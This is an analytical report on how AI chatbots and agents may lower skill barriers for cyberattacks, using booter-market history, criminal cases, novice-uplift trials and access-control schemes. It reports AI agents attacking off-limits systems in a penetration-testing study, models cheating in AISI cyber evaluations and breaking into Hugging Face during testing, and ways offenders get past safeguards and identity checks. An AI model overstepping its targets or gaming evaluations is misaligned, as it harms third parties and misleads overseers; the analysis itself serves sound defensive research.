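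Someone who takes advice from a chatbot has to run the commands, notice when one fails and describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer. With an agent, the user sets a goal and the software runs the commands, reads the error messages and tries again. Booter services have also always carried out the attack for the customer.

Criminals increasingly use AI to carry out attacks. AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which took place from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but several of the people in its cases had training. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group were studying computing at university, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

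The closest to a novice among them may be a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone in the spring of 2026. This person took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaigning platform. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI closing the gap between low-level hacktivists and professional groups, but doesn't say what this hacktivist could do before using AI. The hacktivist also built a scanner to find other people's access keys for AI services, and used the stolen keys to run the hacking campaign for a month.

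### Teenagers in Japan

Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who allegedly used ChatGPT to build a program that opened fraudulent contracts with the phone company Rakuten Mobile (AFP, *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts*, 2025). The boys bought stolen passwords and card details online to use with the program, and allegedly sold at least 2,500 contracts for about 7.5 million yen ($50,000). ChatGPT helped with the automation, but they still depended on a criminal market for the stolen data.

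In December 2025 police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over a cyberattack on the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), he used a program created with ChatGPT to obtain about 7.25 million membership records, and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun.

Someone also shared the program in a group chat. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*, from July 2026, reports that police suspect others of taking part, including a boy who was then in his last year of primary school. The 18-year-old, who denies some of the allegations, began teaching himself to program at about eight and once came third in a cybersecurity contest. If the younger boy took part, he may have needed only a copy of somebody else's program, and novices could get such programs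 long before ChatGPT.

In the third case, a 15-year-old allegedly cancelled more than 46,000 subscriptions to the anime streaming service Bandai Channel in November 2025, and the service shut down for over a month. Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that the teenager had taught himself programming and found a flaw by studying the service's network traffic. When the company blocked him, he kept changing his internet address. According to Hiru News, he told police that he wrote the cancellation code himself, but it ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT for help and finished it in another programming language. He seems to have had the skill to carry out the attack without ChatGPT, though it would probably have taken him longer.

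Australian police also say a chatbot wrote code for a man they charged over a breach of court data and gave him "coaching", according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). Evidence that a suspect used AI doesn't establish what he could have done without it, whereas a controlled trial can compare how people perform with and without AI.

### Novices with chatbots

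*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the main trial, which the research institute RAND ran for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI, and the other half, the control group, could not. The models, all used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for three attack chains, each a sequence of tasks that make up a complete attack.

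On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either.

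The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. If about half of the participants were novices, about 40 novices had AI and about 40 did not. A difference of 18 points would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. The models' safeguards also hindered some people. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of that half needed three or more follow-up messages.

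### The same challenges with an agent

The trial's results were out of date by the time they appeared. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20 in AI use, about the price of a month's booter subscription. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

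This tested the agent, which RAND's researchers operated themselves. A novice would still have to install the software, although a chatbot can help with that. The target systems had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. One model also picked up where a different model had left off, which made its task easier. AISI found in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so success rates for agents can overstate what they can do against a real target. Still, the gap between an agent that finishes in an hour and people who fail in eight is too large for these flaws alone to explain.

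The later study used models that were about eight months newer, and an agent instead of a chatbot. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a February 2026 estimate from AISI, which measures the length of cybersecurity tasks, in human expert time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would slightly more than triple in eight months.

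Nobody appears to have tested the 2025 models as agents on these challenges, or the 2026 models as chatbots, so we can't tell how much the newer models and the switch to agents each contributed. Agents were already available when the trial began, and the extortionist who attacked 17 organisations was using Claude Code that summer. The trial therefore measured how much a chatbot could help novices in 2025, and probably understated how much AI could help a novice willing to install an agent.

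Models have improved since April too. At AISI's estimated rate, models in December 2026 would be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as those they could complete in August 2025, and the newest models were ahead of that trend in May. AISI also found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as commercial models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap has held, people can now download a model roughly as capable as those that solved RAND's challenges, though running it would take expensive hardware.

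### People and agents together

No published trial seems to have tested novices with a current agent. The closest substitute is *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 people who had already done penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched them into 20 pairs by experience and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

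Participants had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical test networks, and experts scored each weakness from 1 to 8 points by severity. The agent also attempted the task once on its own. The table gives the averages for the two groups and the agent's results.

| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
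| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions against off-limits systems | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

The agent alone scored higher than the assisted participants did on average, although the best score, 158, came from a participant without AI. The agent alone never got from the outer part of the network to the inner part. The assisted participants stepped in 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, and in nearly half of those interventions they told the agent what to do next. A novice can also give instructions, but may not know which ones are useful. A novice who simply set the agent running would presumably do about as well as the agent did alone, which is far better than most novices could manage unaided but is not a deep intrusion.

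The agent also went outside the permitted targets, and human supervision didn't reliably stop it. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI attacked or scanned something off limits, compared with two of the 20 without it. An unskilled attacker might have even less control over what an agent targets, and could do serious damage by accident, as Mirai's operators did.

Hacking contests give mixed evidence about less skilled people. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief, 2026) reports on a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled ones did worse with it. But the teams chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The organiser, Hack The Box, counted 156 AI teams and 1,337 others, so the comparison seems to leave out more than a quarter of the entrants.

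*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that contestants with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience reached competitive scores, while those with moderate security knowledge who were new to AI solved few challenges. A smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), compared one beginner, who used an AI agent, with 29 earlier contestants, but one person's result is weak evidence about novices in general.

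These findings could be consistent if the skill that matters is shifting from hacking to working with AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in biology. Novices with AI were far more accurate than novices without it, but the models often did better alone than with a novice's help. If the same is true of hacking, a trial of novices with chatbots would underestimate what novices could do by handing the whole task to an agent.

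### Ability and the wish to attack

The criminal cases can't show how often novices succeed with AI, because nobody knows how many have asked it to help with an attack, how many got useful help or how many failed. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked notable and novel ones rather than typical ones. AWS learned so much about the attackers it described because they were careless, so the record may be missing more cautious offenders, as well as beginners who gave up before any victim noticed them.

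Leaked booter databases don't have this problem, because they also list people who signed up and did nothing. AI companies could in principle calculate a comparable figure from their own logs, but neither of Anthropic's reports gives the number of accounts that sought help with an attack.

Unlike criminal cases, controlled trials count everyone who tried, including those who failed. But the participants had agreed to attack a target built for the purpose, with permission and no reason to fear the police. Researchers can therefore estimate how much AI improves the chance of success among people who try, but not how many would try in real life. That number could be much smaller than in a trial, since most people who opened a booter account never ordered an attack.

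The suspects' reported motives vary too. The boy who attacked Bandai Channel had no grudge against the company but enjoyed analysing network traffic, which gave him a reason to do the technical work himself. A typical booter customer wants an opponent offline and would gain nothing from doing that work. Money is a stronger reason to attempt other crimes, such as extortion, but RAND's challenges ended when the participant completed the attack, so they didn't test whether a novice could also collect a payment and avoid arrest.

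Ability and motivation also affect each other. AI may have helped novices in RAND's trial partly by keeping them from giving up. An attack that takes eight frustrating hours appeals mainly to people who badly want the result or enjoy the process, while one that takes an agent less than an hour requires much less determination. Agents could therefore increase the number of people who try as well as the share who succeed. A trial that recruits participants and assigns them a target would miss any increase in the number who try.

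## How much attack volume changes when skill barriers fall

No attack counts predate booters, so the evidence on easier access is indirect. It comes from occasions when PayPal, a forum owner or the police made attacking slightly harder. Those cases give a rough idea of how many attacks depend on easy access, but using them to forecast what happens when access gets easier requires several assumptions, some of them shaky.

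### Attackers times attacks

The number of attacks in a week, V, is the number of active attackers, A, times the average number of attacks each one launches, r:

V = A × r

The booter service vDOS had 2,779 paying customers and launched 138,010 attacks during the eight weeks that researchers watched it in the winter of 2014–15. That is about 17,250 attacks a week, or about six per customer if every customer was active every week.

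On a logarithmic scale the two parts add up, which makes it easy to see how much each contributed to a change:

ln(V₁/V₀) = ln(A₁/A₀) + ln(r₁/r₀)

If the number of attackers doubles and each launches 10 percent fewer attacks, the changes in natural logs sum to 0.693 − 0.105 = 0.588, so total attacks rise to 1.8 times their original level.

A lower skill barrier should mainly raise A. Someone who already has a booter account gains little when attacking becomes easy for beginners. Better tools, such as software that sends orders automatically, mainly raise r.

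The average r can mislead because it changes whenever the mix of attackers changes. The booters that came back after the December 2022 seizures kept about a quarter of their visits, while the ten most successful kept 57 percent of their attacks. Attacks per visit therefore rose to about 2.3 times their earlier level. This could happen without any individual attacking more if the 75 percent of visitors who left had ordered only 43 percent of the attacks, or about a quarter as many each as those who stayed. This calculation is rough because the visit figure covers more sites than the attack figure.

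The fall in visits also overstates the fall in visitors. Vu and colleagues report that the average visitor came to a booter's site about twice a day before the seizures and about once a day afterwards. If that was also true of the revived sites, the 80 to 90 percent fall in visits that they report means 60 to 80 percent fewer visitors.

### Growth while the skill barrier stood still

Attacks grew by about 1 percent a week between June 2016 and April 2019, doubling every 69 weeks (ln 2 ÷ 0.010). Ordering an attack took the same few clicks throughout, so attack volume can multiply without any change in the skill required. Attributing a rise in attacks to AI therefore requires showing that they grew faster than they would have without it.

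Some of the growth may come from better measurement, because most of it was in attacks that used directory servers, which the honeypots record unusually well. A customer who switched to directory servers would have become more visible without attacking more often.

British attack growth paused during the police adverts, which suggests that newcomers were driving it. Estimating how many newcomers the adverts turned away requires knowing how long customers stay.

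Suppose the average attacker stays ten weeks, everyone attacks equally often, and the adverts deter a constant quarter of newcomers. With T(t) as the old trend in British attacks and T(0) as their level when the adverts began, attacks t weeks later would be:

V(t) = 0.75 × T(t) + 0.25 × T(0) × e^(−t/10)

The second term represents existing customers, who leave gradually. On the British figures, attacks would fall by about 7 percent in the first ten weeks and return to their starting level by the end of June. In noisy weekly data, that would look much like the flat line observed. If customers stayed for less time, the dip would be deeper and the recovery earlier, while much longer stays would require the adverts to deter more people. A quarter is therefore a plausible share of newcomers deterred, if the adverts were responsible at all and most attacks on Britain came from inside the country.

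### Five obstacles compared

The table compares the main cases. The last column converts each fall in attacks into the rise that would follow if the obstacle disappeared. For example, if an obstacle cuts attacks from 100 to 70, removing it would raise them by 43 percent.

| Case | What the customer had to get past | Change in people | Change in attacks | Implied rise without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
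| vDOS loses PayPal, 2015–16 | Learning to pay in Bitcoin | 11% of PayPal customers switched | −40% at vDOS, no visible fall overall | 0 to 67% |
| HackForums closes its booter section, 2016 | Finding a booter elsewhere | Unknown | −30% for 13 weeks | 43% |
| British adverts, 2018 | A warning | About a quarter fewer newcomers (modelled) | −14% on average for six months | 16% |
| Seizures, December 2022 | Finding a new address or another booter | Visits down 80–90% | −13% to −43% for six weeks | 15 to 75% |
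| Seizures, May 2023 | Finding a new address again | Visits to sites revived after the first wave down 70%, recovering in two weeks | None detected | About 0 |

The last column depends on several assumptions:

- **The obstacle caused the fall.** This is doubtful for December 2022, when Christmas may explain much of the fall.
- **The attacks didn't move somewhere the researchers couldn't see.** Some of vDOS's lost customers may have gone to other booters.
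- **Adding and removing an obstacle have equal and opposite effects.** A customer who loses PayPal already knows what a booter is and may have a grudge to settle. Someone who has never heard of booters won't start attacking because payment gets easier.
- **The response lasts.** HackForums never reopened its booter section, yet attacks were back on trend after 13 weeks, presumably because customers found other ways to choose a booter. Spread over a year, that dip removed about 7.5 percent of attacks, and the 2022 dip removed between 1.5 and 5 percent.

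The cases together suggest that a small obstacle cuts total attacks by between zero and about a third, usually for one to three months. A reasonable single figure is 15 percent, which is close to the estimate for the British adverts and to the two more precise estimates for December 2022, though the December estimates do not separate out any Christmas effect. Removing an obstacle that cuts attacks by 15 percent would raise them by about 18 percent, equal to 16 weeks of ordinary growth at the 2016–19 rate.

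Raising or lowering a barrier changes the number of people involved much more than the number of attacks, as the vDOS and December 2022 rows show. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the least committed participants. The people who arrive when a barrier falls are probably much like those who leave when it rises, so they would each add fewer attacks than existing customers do.

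### Obstacles in other crimes

Research on other crimes gives some reason to think the booter figures are high. Collier and colleagues cite a study by David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni, which found that Operation Onymous, a police action against online drug markets, reduced the number of active dealers and, to a smaller extent, drug consumption for about two months, with no observable long-term effect. Drug markets have generally proved more resilient than they would be if their members simply weighed benefits against drawbacks. Collier and colleagues conclude that the booter market is unusually susceptible to police action.

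One likely reason is that many booter customers have little at stake. A teenager who is angry about losing a game will calm down before getting past an obstacle that takes an afternoon, but someone who makes a living from fraud will put in the time.

Obstacles that look equally inconvenient can also have quite different effects. Collier and colleagues cite work by Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero on aeroplane hijackings between 1931 and 2003, which found that metal detectors and tougher enforcement reduced hijackings significantly but tighter screening of baggage and customers did not. A range of estimated effects that starts at zero is therefore about right for an obstacle nobody has tested.

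### The step that nobody measured

Learning to use Bitcoin is a small hurdle compared with building a botnet, which booters made unnecessary for their customers. Estimates of the effect of removing that skill barrier vary widely when extrapolated from small hurdles. If the barrier was equivalent to five hurdles that each cut attacks by 15 percent, removing it would have multiplied attacks by about 2.3. If it was equivalent to ten hurdles that each cut attacks by 30 percent, removing it would have multiplied them by about 35. Nobody knows how many small hurdles a skill barrier is equivalent to, or whether their effects multiply like this.

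The 33 groups of command servers running Mirai's free code launched about 98 recorded attacks a day, while vDOS's 2,779 paying customers launched about 2,460. Counting each Mirai group as one attacker, vDOS had 84 times as many attackers but only 25 times as many attacks, because each customer launched about 0.9 attacks a day, against three for each Mirai group. In natural logarithms, the larger number of attackers contributes +4.43 and the lower rate per attacker −1.21, for a total of +3.22.

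This comparison is crude. The count of 33 leaves out anyone who paid a Mirai operator for attacks, which overstates the gap in the number of attackers. But vDOS was only one booter, while the Mirai figures are meant to cover every group using the code, which understates the gap. The two groups also had different options, since anyone who could run Mirai could have bought a subscription instead. Still, the comparison suggests that turning a free but hard-to-use tool into a service can multiply the number of attackers tens of times over, with the newcomers attacking less often.

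### A risk model that counts attackers

Most assessments of AI and hacking measure what a model can do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also estimate how many people would use it. Their formula for expected yearly harm is:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first two factors, attackers and attempts, are the A and r of the booter calculation. The researchers define "volume uplift" as the product of these two factors with AI divided by their product without it. They also use a logarithmic scale to attribute increases in harm to each factor.

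*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general procedure that starts from a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete particular hacking tasks. Murray and colleagues applied this procedure to nine scenarios, from an amateur sending fake invoices to a state running an espionage campaign. They considered the best AI available in late 2025 and a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every problem in two test sets. Models have improved much since then, so the hypothetical system is probably the better guide to the present.

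Harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with 2025 AI, most for the amateur. Attack volume increased most for the amateur and for a group of one to three people who steal data using bought passwords. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of an increase in any scenario. The reasons given for this included a lack of infrastructure and a greater risk of being caught, both familiar from the booter market.

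The DDoS scenario, one of the nine, has little to do with booter customers. The attackers are a syndicate comparable to ten experienced professionals, with up to $1 million to spend, who knock banks or retailers offline for hours or days and may demand a ransom. The scenario's modelled harm rose with AI, though some of the separate factors fell. Murray and colleagues think such falls partly reflect how they produced their estimates.

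Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 people approached took part, giving estimates before and after a group discussion. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The humans disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. The researchers describe all their results as illustrative and advise against using the numbers for decisions.

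The number of attackers is thus the part of the model experts know least about. For booters, at least, a modeller could replace their guess with a count from the leaked databases.

Like the booter record, the model can't measure growth in attacks that AI might make possible for the first time. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Presumably no such attacks happen now, and volume uplift is undefined in that case because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The model also leaves out defenders' responses and assumes that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues propose adding a fifth factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

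### Where AI differs from a booter

A chatbot removes only a few small obstacles, because its user still has to carry out the attack. An AI agent is closer to a booter, but it doesn't come with the servers and reflectors that a booter subscription includes. That infrastructure is most of what a DDoS attack requires, but lacking it may hardly matter when breaking into a badly protected server, since one ordinary computer can be enough.

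Booters also sell a single kind of attack, usually over in minutes, while AI can help with many kinds that vary widely in harm. Counting attacks works fairly well when they are all alike, but badly for crimes in which most attempts fail, because AI could raise the success rate as well as the number of attempts. If attempts rose by 13 percent and the chance of success doubled, there would be about 2.3 times as many successful attacks, but a count of attempts would show only the 13 percent rise.

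Finding a booter takes some effort, and the HackForums case suggests that this effort deters people. A beginner who already uses an AI system for homework or coding doesn't have to find a criminal market, learn who is trustworthy or pay a stranger. Based on the HackForums estimate, removing that step alone could increase attacks by up to 43 percent, though a beginner would still have to think of asking and then get past the safeguards. Attackers would also be harder to count from outside, because opening an account with an AI company, unlike opening one with a booter, doesn't indicate an interest in attacking.

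The limits on the booter market may also be weaker for AI. Booter operators quit because upkeep was dull, and software that does the upkeep removes one reason to quit. Botnet owners had to share a limited number of vulnerable devices, but Hughes and colleagues suggest that badly written AI code may create many new targets. They found little discussion of this on the forums beyond mentions of some easily attacked websites.

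Competition can raise volume as well as limit it. Hughes and colleagues describe forum members who earn advertising money from low-quality websites. Chatbots and Google's AI summaries took away some of their readers, so they used AI to produce more pages to make up for the lower income from each. Some people who run sexual chat scams did the opposite, because customers had grown wary of automated messages and would pay more to talk to a real person. When AI floods a market, attempts per offender can therefore rise or fall depending on whether the remaining victims still respond to automated ones.

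### Three illustrations

The following figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. They start with 1,000 attackers who each launch six attacks a week, the vDOS average, or 6,000 in total. New attackers are assumed to launch 1.5 attacks a week, a quarter of that average, because the visitors who left the seized booters also seem to have launched about a quarter as many.

In the first illustration, AI only gives advice. It brings in 100 new attackers, and existing ones use it to work 10 percent faster. In the second, agents carry out whole attacks. The number of attackers grows tenfold, far less than the 84-fold gap between Mirai and vDOS, and existing attackers double their output. The third matches the second, except that attackers compete for a scarce resource, such as vulnerable devices, that can support only twice the original attack volume.

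| Illustration | Attacks by existing attackers | Attacks by new attackers | Total a week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives advice | 6,600 | 150 | 6,750 | 1.1 times |
| AI carries out attacks | 12,000 | 13,500 | 25,500 | 4.3 times |
| AI carries out attacks, scarce devices | Shares of a capped total | Shares of a capped total | 12,000 | 2 times |

The result of the second illustration depends heavily on how active the newcomers are. If they attacked as often as the original attackers first did, the total would be 66,000, or 11 times the starting figure. If instead safeguards kept out half of the newcomers and didn't slow down existing attackers, the total would be 18,750, about three times the starting figure. About 15 percent of users in the leaked databases launched an attack, so at that rate some 60,000 people would have to try the tool to produce the 9,000 new attackers needed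 for tenfold growth.

The 12.5 percent rise in the advice illustration would be nearly impossible to detect, because the booter market grew by that much in 12 ordinary weeks and Christmas can move the counts by more. The forum evidence up to July 2026 fits the advice illustration best. Since agents have already completed RAND's test attacks, the second illustration depends less on capability than on how many novices decide to use an agent. They are unlikely to rush to do so for attacks they can already buy for $10. Larger increases are more likely in crimes that have never had a cheap service, need no botnet and pay well enough to attract people who wouldn't bother with a booter.

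## Which interventions could carry over to AI

Each booter intervention took away something customers needed, such as a way to pay, a place to find a booter, or confidence that nobody objected. People who want AI's help with an attack need some of the same things. But while booter operators earn money from attackers, these people mostly deal with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't want attackers as customers and can see what they type.

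The table pairs each booter intervention with its closest AI counterpart. No study appears to have measured the effect of any AI counterpart on the number of attacks, so the case for each rests on how it works and what the booter version achieved.

| Booter intervention | AI counterpart | Tried? | Whom it would mostly stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal restricts operators' accounts | Identity checks before a model helps with risky hacking work | Yes | Casual novices |
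| A forum bans booter adverts | Removing adverts for criminal chatbots and resold accounts | Partly | Novices who find sellers by searching |
| Police seize websites | Account bans and lawsuits against resellers | Yes | Resellers' customers, for a while |
| Police buy warning adverts | Legal warnings in search results or in the chat | Refusal notices only | People unsure whether an act is illegal |
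| Police run fake booters | Police run fake criminal AI services | Not publicly | Novices who buy from strangers |

### Identity checks for the riskiest requests

After vDOS lost access to PayPal, only 11 percent of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. AI companies' closest equivalent to that obstacle is an identity check, which they require only for hacking work that would help an attacker as much as a defender.

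OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why the company considers the person as well as the request. Someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may plan to fix the flaws or to exploit them, and the request looks the same either way.

By August the scheme had two levels. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue switches off the filters that screen security requests, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for hacking tasks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and other customer checks. Since 1 September they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, which is much harder to steal than a password. Anyone without one goes back to ordinary access.

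OpenAI tested its models on sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. The ordinary model completed 1.5 percent of them, the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2 percent, and the restricted cyber model completed 95 percent. These results probably overstate how much the checks would hold back a determined user. OpenAI wrote the test and trained the restricted model to refuse less. Its published example is an outright request for a tool to get past a computer's password store, whereas forum members who got real help from AI mostly asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code.

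Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access, in place since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and writing attack code. Only organisations can get it, for up to 75 people. Specialized Access, limited to 25 people, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews the applications together with the U.S. government. Individual applicants need photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and users of the free plan can't join. Every tier bans denial-of-service attacks, so someone looking for a booter service would gain nothing by applying.

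A teenager who wouldn't learn to use Bitcoin is unlikely to send a photo of his passport and a description of his security work to a company that keeps records of what he asks. The identity check works partly as an obstacle and partly as a reminder that somebody knows who he is. A committed offender could get around it with help from others. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes sellers who offer face swaps, fake selfies and altered documents for getting past remote identity checks, mainly to open accounts for fraud. Offenders could also steal access from someone who has already passed. Anthropic tries to limit the damage from stolen access by making Defense Access organisations replace their API keys, the codes that let software use a model without logging in, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier.

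Restricting models also leads them to refuse requests from lawful users. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. In one awkward case, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face during testing in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's responders could not use the leading models while dealing with the break-in, according to a security executive quoted in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026).

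Security students are in a worse position than employed defenders. An individual can get only Anthropic's lowest tier, which excludes penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws), skills that many students want to learn. A university could apply as an organisation, but the requirements for the next tier, including background checks and evidence of a testing team's past work, suit an employer better than a classroom. Students can still learn from the textbooks and practice systems people used before AI, but they lack an advantage that others have.

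Members also give up some privacy, which will keep causing disputes in programmes that give people more freedom but monitor them more closely. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports an angry reaction when OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. OpenAI's safety lead later said that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data to prevent abuse.

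O’Shei (2026) makes a stronger objection in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*. Large companies get the restricted models first, but the free software they depend on often comes from volunteers without a security budget. When equally capable models become widely available, attackers will use them against those volunteers. Both companies have partly addressed this. Anthropic lists open-source maintainers among the individuals who can apply, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes security tools and credits for selected maintainers. But OpenAI has so far given its newest cyber model only to a limited group of Daybreak Red customers.

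O'Shei accepts that the restriction gives defenders time, so its value depends on how they use it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind commercial ones, the gap AISI found earlier in 2026, defenders have roughly half a year. Johnson reports that OpenAI's model found at least 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The software's owners have patched them. Installing a patch stops later attackers from using that flaw, whichever model they have, but many people don't install patches, as Mirai's routers and cameras showed.

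### Resold accounts and criminal chatbots

People who can't or won't pass a check can look for someone else's account. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found sellers offering 70 to 90 percent off normal prices. Customers pay in cryptocurrency for a key, and the seller passes their requests through accounts opened with fake details to collect free credits. Other sellers offer stolen logins. A configuration mistake at one discount service exposed nearly 900 active users.

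Many of those users probably aren't criminals. They want a lower price or live somewhere the American companies don't serve, and Kirk notes that some may not realise they are breaking the AI company's rules. The market can still help criminals hide, because tracing a request made through a stolen account leads an investigator to the account's owner rather than the attacker.

Restricting advertising could carry over to AI. After HackForums closed its booter section in 2016, attacks fell by up to 30 percent, although the closure didn't disable any booters. AI services also advertise openly. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot for criminals that appears in Google's results and has a public page with five price levels. Google could remove such pages from its results, as it has done with booters at the National Crime Agency's request.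 Sellers would fall back on Telegram, but booter sellers also had alternatives then, and they still seem to have lost customers because of the closure.

A campaign against criminal chatbots would have less to gain than the campaign against booters, though, because booters worked and most of these chatbots offer little that an ordinary model doesn't. A novice who loses $50 to one of them has learned nothing useful and may be put off. Removing the bad sellers could even help the remaining buyers find one whose product works. Resold access to Claude or ChatGPT is the better target because it does work, and Rapid7 reports that stolen access to legitimate services, along with free tools, is often the default choice at the cheap end of the market.

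Police can also close markets for stolen logins of all kinds. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a 14-country operation against LeakBase, a forum for stolen data, in which police seized users' accounts, private messages and internet address logs. Those records could lead police to buyers as well as sellers, as the Webstresser database did. Nobody has published a count of stolen AI accounts on sale before and after such a closure.

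AI companies control the supply, so they can act without waiting for the police. They can look for accounts that behave like a reseller's, with many people's unrelated requests arriving through one login. They can also make fake accounts more expensive to create. At one AI video company, Kirk and colleagues logged more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from only 251 internet addresses, an average of about 420 each. Kirk recommends requiring passkeys for new accounts, which the team had not yet seen in any sign-up fraud. For honest customers, this would add little more than a step at registration, although that step would be harder for people on shared or old devices.

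### Account bans and lawsuits

The simplest takedown is a ban. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Anthropic blocked people who had tried to write phishing emails and malicious code, including some with little skill who wanted step-by-step instructions. A ban sets a novice back more than the seizure of a booter's domain would, because the novice loses the account and its history and learns that someone noticed. A committed offender loses only the time it takes to get another account. Companies publish selected cases but not how many banned users return or move to a competitor. A student banned by mistake while practising on a legal target has few ways to prove it, which is a reason to pair bans with an appeal process.

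Microsoft went further and sued a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members collected customers' login details exposed on public websites, used them to get into AI services, changed what the services would produce, and resold access with instructions. Microsoft divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, often with different levels of service, and users who paid for them. Booters have much the same structure. The users mostly wanted sexual images of celebrities, so the case is evidence about resellers of AI access, not about novice hackers.

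Microsoft filed the suit in December 2024 against ten people whose names it didn't know. A court let it seize a website that the group relied on. After the filings became public in January, the group's members speculated about who the defendants were, posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers online, and emailed those lawyers to blame one another. In February Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

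Microsoft says this reaction demonstrates that such measures disrupt a criminal network and deter its members. The reaction does show that the members were rattled, and suspicion among people who have to rely on each other is one of the more useful effects of a seizure. But Microsoft published no before-and-after count of misuse. The only hint of the group's size is an emailed tip from an anonymous informant, who may have been a rival, about a relay service with more than 3,500 users.

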